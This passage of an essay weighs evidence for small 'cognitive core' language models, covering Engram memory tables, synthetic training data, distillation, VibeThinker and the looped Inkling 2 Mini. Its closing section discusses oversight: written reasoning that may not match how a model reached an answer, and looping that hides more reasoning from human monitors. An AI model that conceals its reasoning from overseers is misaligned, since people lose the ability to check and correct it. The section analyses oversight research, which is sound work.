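3. It joins the vectors from those rows into one memory vector. Different phrases can land on the same row, which is why each group gets eight rows and not one.
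4. A gate compares the memory with the network's current state, which reflects the earlier text. The gate's value is σ(h·k/√d), where h is the normalized state, k is a normalized key computed from the memory, d is the length of these vectors and σ squeezes the result to between 0 and 1. If the memory doesn't fit the context, the value is close to zero.
5. Engram multiplies the memory's content by this value and, after a small smoothing step, adds it to the network's state. In the main experiment it does so at layers 2 and 15 of 30.

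The control was a mixture-of-experts model, a common design that divides much of the network into blocks called experts and uses only a few of them for any one token. The parameters used for a given token, called active parameters, are therefore a small part of the total. Cheng and colleagues made a second model by removing 17 of the control's 72 selectable experts from each layer and reallocating their parameters to a table with 5.7 billion parameters. Both models had 26.7 billion parameters in total, 3.8 billion of them active, and were trained on the same 262 billion tokens in the same order. The experiment also included a small model without selectable experts and a model with a larger table.

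| Test (score in %) | No selectable experts, 4.1B total | Experts only, 26.7B total | Experts and Engram, 26.7B total | Experts and larger Engram, 39.5B total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia from memory (TriviaQA) | 33.0 | 48.8 | 50.7 | 51.8 |
| Facts about named things (PopQA) | 15.1 | 19.2 | 19.4 | 21.2 |
| Academic exam questions (MMLU) | 48.6 | 57.4 | 60.4 | 60.6 |
| Mixed reasoning tasks (BBH) | 42.8 | 50.9 | 55.9 | 57.5 |
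| Reasoning about a passage (DROP) | 41.6 | 55.7 | 59.0 | 60.7 |
| Grade-school maths (GSM8K) | 35.5 | 58.4 | 60.6 | 62.6 |
| Competition maths (MATH) | 15.2 | 28.3 | 30.7 | 30.6 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 26.8 | 37.8 | 40.8 | 38.4 |

Reasoning improved, mostly by more than recall did. The score on mixed reasoning tasks rose by 5 points, compared with 1.9 for trivia and 0.2 for facts about named things. A gain of two or three points on one test could be noise, but the Engram model beat a control of equal size on every benchmark in the study.

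Cheng and colleagues say this is because the table frees the early layers for other work. The internal state at layer 5 of the Engram model was most similar to the state at about layer 12 of the control, as if the network had become deeper. The Engram model also used its context window better, which matters for a cognitive core that has to read what it looks up. Even an earlier version that was no better than the control at predicting text scored 97.0% on a test of finding several items hidden in a long text, against 84.2% for the control.

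The researchers also switched off the table in the trained model. The model kept only 29–44% of its scores on factual tests but 81–93% on reading comprehension. They considered the results on other kinds of task too noisy to interpret. The difference looks like the separation in claim 1, with facts in the table and the ability to use a text in the network. But the model had never trained without its table, so some of the drop may come from the sudden change. The table is also indexed by phrases of two or three tokens, so removing it may stop the model from recognizing a name without erasing what the rest of the network has stored about that person.

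Engram supports only a weaker version of claim 2, because the Engram model retains at least as much knowledge as the control. Keeping some of the memorized material out of the layers that do the computing seems to help, which is a reason to store knowledge differently but not to discard it.

The model also doesn't get any smaller, since the table uses the parameters removed from the experts. But the design can save on hardware. Which rows the model needs depends only on the tokens in the text, so a computer can fetch them early from ordinary memory, which is cheaper than the memory on a graphics processor. A table of 100 billion parameters stored this way slowed an eight-billion-parameter model by only 2.8%. *Let the Gate Decide* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash already uses the design, and *NGM* (2026) reports a similar table in Qwen3.8-Flash-Next.

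### Training on cleaned-up data

Karpathy's plan, claim 4, starts with cleaning the training data. The French company Pleias has tried something similar with SYNTH, a training set written entirely by language models. *SYNTH* (2025) describes how Pleias started with 50,000 Wikipedia articles on topics that volunteers consider essential to an encyclopedia. Small specialized models turned these into exercises, such as answering questions from sources, editing text and writing stories, and Pleias added arithmetic problems. The models that wrote the exercises were often given the answer but had to reason as if they didn't have it. SYNTH therefore trains a model on how to reach an answer as well as on the answer itself.

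Pleias trained two models on fewer than 200 billion tokens of this data. Pleias says models with similar or lower performance use 10 to 50 times as many. The larger model, Baguettotron, has 321 million parameters in an unusually deep stack of 80 layers. According to its model card, Pleias' *Baguettotron*, its performance is close to that of Qwen-0.6B, a model almost twice its size, on tests of academic knowledge, maths and retrieval. The smaller model, Monad, has 56 million parameters and still scores above chance on these tests.

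This is encouraging for claim 4, but weaker evidence than the Engram experiment, because Pleias compared Baguettotron with other developers' models, which differ in design as well as data. The benchmarks also favour SYNTH to some extent, since they draw on school exercises and SYNTH consists largely of exercises. Pleias left out code, and accepts that training only on synthetic data won't yet produce a "gpt-5 at home".

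SYNTH doesn't try to remove facts either. One of its main components teaches the model to memorize the Wikipedia articles, so it is closer to Karpathy's "basic curriculum" than to a test of whether a model can do without knowledge. Baguettotron does worse on most tasks when it answers without first writing out its reasoning, especially recalling encyclopedic facts, so recall seems to depend partly on reasoning, at least in this model. Karpathy also worries that text written by models is too uniform. Pleias reports that random constraints on the exercises and a wide range of tasks solve most of this problem.

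*building a cognitive core 1*, which borrows Karpathy's term, has a better control. It trained models with 0.8 billion parameters on mathematical text and on three synthetic versions of it. Training on synthetic data improved scores on two maths benchmarks, and it took far fewer tokens to match the final performance of the model trained on the original text. Since every version was about maths, the experiment shows that rewriting data can help a small model reason, but it doesn't show that forgetting facts helps.

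Two other projects have similar aims. Peng, Fang and Sun (2026), in *Digital Metabolism*, propose unlearning facts to obtain a "pure neural logic core". *HRM-Text* (2026) describes a compact model that reuses its layers and does well on maths benchmarks without the trillions of training tokens that are now common. The paper suggests pairing such a "compact reasoning core" with an external store of facts, but the model doesn't have one yet.

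### The size of the core

Most of the models in these experiments have well under a billion parameters and score far below the best models. A comparison at a fixed size can show that one design is better than another, but not how capable a model the better design could produce. If a 382-million-parameter model matches a 7-billion-parameter model at stating facts, it doesn't follow that a billion-parameter model could match a trillion-parameter model at reasoning.

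The Engram study contains some evidence against a small core. The model without selectable experts had as many active parameters as the others and read the same text, but it had only 4.1 billion parameters in total. It scored 15.2% on competition maths, while the model with 26.7 billion scored 28.3%. Parameters that a model uses only occasionally can evidently help it solve maths problems, and a lookup table can't replace all of them. In smaller experiments, Cheng and colleagues varied the split of inactive parameters between experts and table. The model did best with only 20–25% of them in the table, and got worse as that share grew to more than half.

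Karpathy could reply that the extra experts mostly make up for poor training data, and that a small core trained on clean data wouldn't need them. Cheng and colleagues gave all their models the same data, so they can't rule this out. To test it, someone would have to train cores of several sizes on clean data, give each access to the same facts, and find the size beyond which reasoning stops improving.

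## Released models and what they imply for forecasts

Released models can't replace that experiment, because they differ in data, training and design as well as size. But they show how well small models already reason, which is relevant to claim 3, that about a billion parameters is enough for a cognitive core. Several also learned from larger models, as Karpathy proposed in claim 4.

### How distillation works

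Ordinary training counts only the token that comes next in the text as correct. In distillation, a small model (the student) learns to match the probabilities that a large model (the teacher) assigns to every possible next token. In Goedecke's example, the text is "one plus one is five". A model trained on the text alone gets the same penalty for predicting "5" as for predicting "sausage", although "5" is nearly right.

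Suppose the text contains "The dog chased the cat", and two students have to predict the last word:

| Next token | Teacher | Student A | Student B |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| ball | 30% | 30% | 5% |
| squirrel | 19% | 19% | 5% |
| theorem | 1% | 1% | 40% |

Ordinary training penalizes each student by −log q(cat), where q is the student's probability. With natural logarithms this comes to 0.69 for both, even though B's other guesses are much worse. Distillation uses

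loss = −Σ p(token) × log q(token),

where p is the teacher's probability and the sum runs over all tokens. This gives 1.07 for student A and 1.82 for student B, so training moves B's probability from "theorem" to "ball" and "squirrel". B learns from one sentence what it could otherwise learn only from many sentences about dogs.

A developer can also train the student on text the teacher generates, which Erdil (2024) describes as a simple form of distillation in *Frontier language models have become much smaller*. Text carries less information per token than the teacher's full probabilities, but it can include worked reasoning, and a developer can collect it without access to the teacher's internals.

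Neither method removes facts. If the teacher gives "1087" a probability of 99% after "William the Conqueror died in", the student learns the date. *A Technique of Pure Reason* notes that students often lose some ability anyway, and suggests that a training method could make them lose memorization but keep reasoning. The only such method it offers is the commenters' idea of putting the facts in the context window.

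### Small models on hard mathematics

VibeThinker-1.5B, from the Chinese company Sina Weibo, is close to the size Karpathy guessed. *Tiny Model, Big Logic* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes how it was made. The team started from an Alibaba model trained mostly on mathematics, trained it on worked solutions, and kept the versions most likely to get at least one of several attempts right. They then used reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers and gave most weight to problems the model solved about half the time. The model's score on AIME 2025, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 4.3% to 74.4%. The starting model dates from September 2024, so it can't have memorized the 2025 questions.

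*VibeThinker-3B* (Xu, Liu et al., 2026) describes a successor with twice as many parameters. Strong teacher models wrote several solutions to each problem, and the researchers trained the model on those that passed checks.

The two papers compare these models with larger ones, including gpt-oss-20b, the OpenAI model that Patel cited as an example of how quickly models are shrinking. It has about 20 billion parameters, about 3.6 billion of them active, and users can set how long it reasons. HMMT is another mathematics competition, and GPQA-Diamond has 198 doctoral-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry.

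| Model (score in %) | Total parameters | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VibeThinker-1.5B | 1.5B | 74.4 | 50.4 | 46.7 |
| VibeThinker-3B | 3B | 91.4 | 89.3 | 70.2 |
| gpt-oss-20b, medium effort | 20B | 72.1 | – | 66.0 |
| gpt-oss-20b, high effort | 20B | 91.7 | 76.7 | 71.5 |
| DeepSeek R1 (January 2025) | 671B | 70.0 | 41.7 | 71.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 671B | 93.1 | 90.2 | 82.4 |
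| Kimi K2.5 | 1T | 96.1 | 95.4 | 87.6 |

VibeThinker-1.5B beat the original DeepSeek R1, a model more than 400 times its size, on both competitions, but trailed it by 25 points on the science questions in GPQA-Diamond. This is the expected result if reasoning fits into a small model and broad knowledge doesn't. But GPQA-Diamond tests reasoning as well as knowledge. VibeThinker-3B scored 23.5 points higher on it than its predecessor with only twice the capacity to store facts, so better reasoning and extra training on science questions probably account for much of the gain.

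The two settings of gpt-oss-20b allow a cleaner comparison because they use the same parameters. Reasoning for longer added 19.6 points on AIME but only 5.5 on GPQA-Diamond. Xu and colleagues found a similar gap when they had VibeThinker-3B make 32 attempts at each problem, check five key claims in each attempt, and choose the answer with the most reliable support. This removed more than half of its errors on HMMT but only about a tenth on GPQA-Diamond. Extra computation evidently helps less when a model may lack the facts.

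Xu and colleagues conclude that reasoning with checkable answers can fit into a compact "reasoning core", while general knowledge needs many parameters to cover all its details. VibeThinker-3B also solved new problems in programming contests held in April and May 2026, where 123 of its 128 submissions passed, one more than GPT-5.2 and five fewer than GPT-5.3-Codex.

These results make claim 3 more plausible than it was in 2025, but they cover a narrow kind of reasoning. The problems are short and self-contained, and a program can usually check the answer. On OJBench, another programming test, VibeThinker-3B scored 38.6%, against 54.7% for Kimi K2.5, and a lack of encyclopedic facts probably doesn't explain that gap. Neither paper tests whether the models can search for information and use what they find. Xu and colleagues released the first model to prove a point about small models, not for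 deployment.

### A looped model that runs on a laptop

Inkling 2 Mini, released in November 2026 by Thinking Machines Lab, works more like the assistant Karpathy described, but it has 26.4 billion parameters. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief, leads the start-up. The model is looped, meaning it runs the middle 12 of its 24 layers three times for every token, so each token goes through 48 layers. Thinking Machines' *Introducing Inkling 2 Mini* (2026) gives 3.4 billion active parameters, or 5.4 billion counting repeated uses.

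The lab followed part of the route in claim 4. According to *Inkling 2 Mini runs on a laptop and built a flight sim* (Constantin, 2026), the lab cut two-thirds of the model's experts, then retrained it on a trillion tokens from a larger internal model. In the lab's tests, leaving out the loops made training 7.5% cheaper, but the model without them needed 2.4 times as much compute at inference to reach the same performance.

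Thinking Machines also trained a research model that can loop a variable number of times. As earlier experiments with looped models suggested, more passes improved its scores on tests with long documents but not on tests of factual recall. The lab writes that "knowledge is mostly a function of total parameter count", and Inkling 2 Mini has about as much knowledge as other models of its size. It compensates with search, and scores higher than other open models of similar size on three tests of search and tool use.

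The gains from looping may be limited. In *A Few Notable Open-Weight Models This Week*, the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka describes Nanbeige 4.2 3B, which runs all its layers twice. Its developers found that more than two passes barely improved the model and made training much slower. But the research version of Inkling kept improving on a test of step-by-step reasoning up to ten passes, twice as many as it had trained with.

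Inkling 2 Mini completed 48.2% of the tasks in DeepSWE, a benchmark of software work. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis combines many tests into its Intelligence Index. Inkling 2 Mini scores 20 on the index, level with Qwen3.8 27B, which uses about five times as many active parameters (Artificial Analysis, *Thinking Machines has released Inkling 2 Mini, an open weights looped transformer*, 2026). OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna scores 28.

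Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described a similar ideal in June 2025. A comment on *A Technique of Pure Reason* summarizes it as a very small, fast model with superhuman reasoning, a context window of a trillion tokens and access to a huge number of tools. Inkling 2 Mini has the tools, but its context window holds a million tokens, a millionth of what Altman wanted. With a trillion tokens, a model could keep a large library in its context window and search much less, but it would still have to find the relevant passage.

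### Whether models know what they don't know

Karpathy expects a cognitive core to recognize when it lacks a fact and look it up. If it makes up an answer instead, a search engine won't help. Artificial Analysis measures how often models make up answers using AA-Omniscience, a test of factual questions that models may decline to answer. The test's hallucination rate is the share of questions a model answered wrongly, out of all those it didn't answer correctly.

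Size alone doesn't produce this ability. Artificial Analysis (2026) found in July that Inkling, Thinking Machines' model with 975 billion parameters, answered 40% of the questions correctly and had a hallucination rate of 63%. Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines Inkling 2 Small* (2026) reports that the rate fell from 61% for Inkling Small to 27% for its successor. The newer model attempted only 53% of the questions, down from 77%, but got slightly more right, 34% against 32%. About 64% of its attempted answers were correct, up from 42%. Skipping questions at random would have reduced the number of correct answers by almost a third, so the model must have skipped mainly questions it would have got wrong.

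This suggests that developers can train models to recognize gaps in their knowledge. But Inkling 2 Small, despite its name, has 594 billion parameters, and the result may not carry over to a model with one billion. The problem would also be harder for a core that lacks most facts, because it would have to decline most factual questions while retaining enough knowledge of each subject to write a good query.

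To look things up reliably, models also need to do well on agent tasks. The evidence on this is mixed and comes from models with far more than a billion parameters. The Decoder reports that Inkling Small, with 276 billion parameters, slightly outscored the much larger Inkling on several reasoning tests but did worse on agent tasks and factual knowledge. Mowshowitz would expect this combination, since he thinks knowledge is integral to thinking.

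Inkling 2 Small, by contrast, scored 46% on AutomationBench, a test of agent tasks, compared with 5% for Inkling Small, but answered hardly any more factual questions correctly. Agent skills can apparently improve a great deal without a similar gain in recall. However, the newer model is twice as large and writes about four times as many tokens per task, so the result doesn't show that a small model could improve as much.

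### How model sizes have changed

The largest models grew quickly until 2023. By Erdil's figures, GPT-1 had 117 million parameters, GPT-3 had 175 billion and GPT-4 had 1.8 trillion. He estimated in December 2024 that leading models had since shrunk, to about 200 billion for GPT-4o and 400 billion for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. OpenAI and Anthropic hadn't disclosed these sizes, so he inferred them from speed and price. For example, GPT-4o produced 100 to 150 tokens per second and cost $10 per million tokens, compared with $60 for the original GPT-4. He warned that his figure for GPT-4o could be wrong by a factor of two.

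Erdil thought demand was a major reason models had become smaller. Once millions of people use a model, running it costs so much that it pays to train a smaller one on more text. Distillation made small models better, and models that write out long reasoning need to produce tokens cheaply. Developers had also learned that earlier models were too large for the amount of text they were trained on, but correcting this could reduce sizes only once. He therefore expected sizes to rise again, and gave an 80% chance that most next-generation models would have more parameters than GPT-4.

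Among open models, total sizes did rise. The best ones in Erdil's article had 70 and 123 billion parameters, all of them active. In 2026, according to Raschka, Inkling has 975 billion parameters (41 billion active), GLM-5.2 has 744 billion (40 billion active), and Kimi K2.5 has a trillion (32 billion active). Inkling 2 Small has 17 billion active parameters, compared with 12 billion for Inkling Small, according to Thinking Machines' *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026). The leading closed developers mostly keep their models' sizes secret, so outsiders can't check Erdil's forecast for those models.

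Developers have thus increased storage while using a smaller share of it for each token. This fits the view that knowledge takes more parameters than thinking does, but it isn't strong evidence for a small core. Different tokens use different experts, and the whole set may contribute to reasoning, as the Engram experiments suggested for mathematics.

### How the forecasts look after 2026

Patel argued that models had become a hundred times smaller in two years while improving, so the core of intelligence might be far smaller than a billion parameters. In mathematics, models have shrunk even faster than he described. VibeThinker-1.5B overtook DeepSeek R1 ten months after R1's release, with less than a 400th of the parameters. VibeThinker-3B then roughly matched gpt-oss-20b with a seventh of the total parameters, though with nearly as many active ones.

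The trend also shows up in broader tests. Inkling 2 Mini scores 20 on the Intelligence Index, while Inkling Small, which is ten times as large and came out earlier in 2026, scores 13. But Patel's trend describes the size needed for a fixed level of ability, and the best open models have grown in the meantime. The trend also doesn't extend to factual recall, where Li found no detectable improvement at a given size. There is also little support for a core of "tens of millions" of parameters, since Pleias' Monad is about that size and scores far below leading models.

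Karpathy's forecast of a productive conversation with a billion-parameter model in 20 years now looks cautious for reasoning. His timeline for agents has held up less well. In October 2025 he told Patel that agents "just don't work" as replacements for employees or interns, and that fixing this would take about a decade. He cited their weak intelligence, limited ability to use a computer and inability to remember what people tell them, and said he based the figure on intuition from some 15 years in the field. Within five months he was directing coding agents all day, so a decade was much too long for software. But his full standard was an agent that learns on the job as a new employee does, which coding benchmarks don't test.

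### Large models as teachers

Small cores wouldn't necessarily end the growth of large models. If Karpathy is right that the core will come from "a much better model still", someone has to train that model first. VibeThinker-3B and Inkling 2 Mini both depended on larger models. The $7,800 that Xu and colleagues report for VibeThinker-1.5B covers only the last stages of training, not the pretraining of the model they started from. A forecast based on that figure would greatly underestimate the cost of training a new small model from scratch.

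Reinforcement learning weakens this dependence, because a student can learn from its own successful attempts and could in principle surpass its teacher. This works best when a program can check the answers. A developer can also spread the cost of one teacher over many students, so there might be fewer large models, though some would still be necessary.

Erdil gives a separate reason to keep building large models. He expects a larger model to make better use of a generous reasoning budget, since a small one may lose track of what it is doing in long tasks or miss complex patterns. VibeThinker's success on mathematics is evidence against this for short problems, but his argument still stands for long agent tasks.

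### Capable models on personal computers

A laptop has to read every active parameter from memory for each token it produces, so memory speed sets a limit:

tokens per second ≤ bytes read from memory per second ÷ bytes read per token.

Thinking Machines assumes a memory speed of 614 gigabytes per second and two bytes per parameter. At 5.4 billion parameter uses per token, Inkling 2 Mini could then produce at most 57 tokens per second, compared with 11 for an ordinary model that uses all of its 27 billion parameters. But Inkling 2 Mini stores most parameters in four bits and takes up about 20 gigabytes. The lab's researchers ran it on a MacBook during a flight, and it built a playable flight simulator in a few minutes.

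Xu and colleagues argue that cheap small models would let universities and smaller companies take part in research that a few large laboratories now dominate. Goedecke shares this hope. Among the futures in which AI succeeds, he calls the one where large models concentrate power in a few laboratories the "grimmest".

But he doubts that most people would choose a small model, because demand moves to the strongest models as models improve. When GPT-3.5 was new, people expected having it on a phone to be transformative. Small models have since overtaken it, but he wrote in 2025 that they "remain mostly toys", because users can get much better results from the large models that companies host.

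Prices in late 2026 support him. Artificial Analysis calculates that a task on its index costs $0.59 with Inkling 2 Mini and $0.15 with GPT-6 Luna, the stronger model. The Inkling figure is for Thinking Machines' hosted version, so someone who already owns a suitable laptop would pay far less. Privacy and offline use are further reasons to run a model at home. But a cognitive core would be much less useful offline unless its owner also stored a library for it to search. Building a flight simulator is a favourable test because it needs few obscure facts.

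### What overseers could see

*A Technique of Pure Reason* argues that a model without memorized facts would be easier to oversee, because it would have to look up the facts it needs and people could read its queries and the results. A model can write reasoning that doesn't reflect how it reached an answer, but completing a task without the information it requires would be much harder. The essay argues that this would help people control AI systems, but doesn't claim that it would give those systems better goals.

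The benefit depends on the design. Search queries in ordinary language are easy to read, but Engram's table and Apple's memory bank store learned numbers that a person can't read directly. Even a complete record of the fetched facts wouldn't show how the model used them.

Looping makes that second problem worse. Thinking Machines measured how long a task, in human working time, its research model could do without writing out any reasoning. The figure rose from 16 seconds with one pass to 37 seconds with three. The written reasoning also became shorter, though it stayed legible, and the model showed no upward trend on tests of sabotage. Looping therefore gives a small model more reasoning per parameter but also hides more of that reasoning. If people run such models on their own laptops, the developer won't see the queries either.
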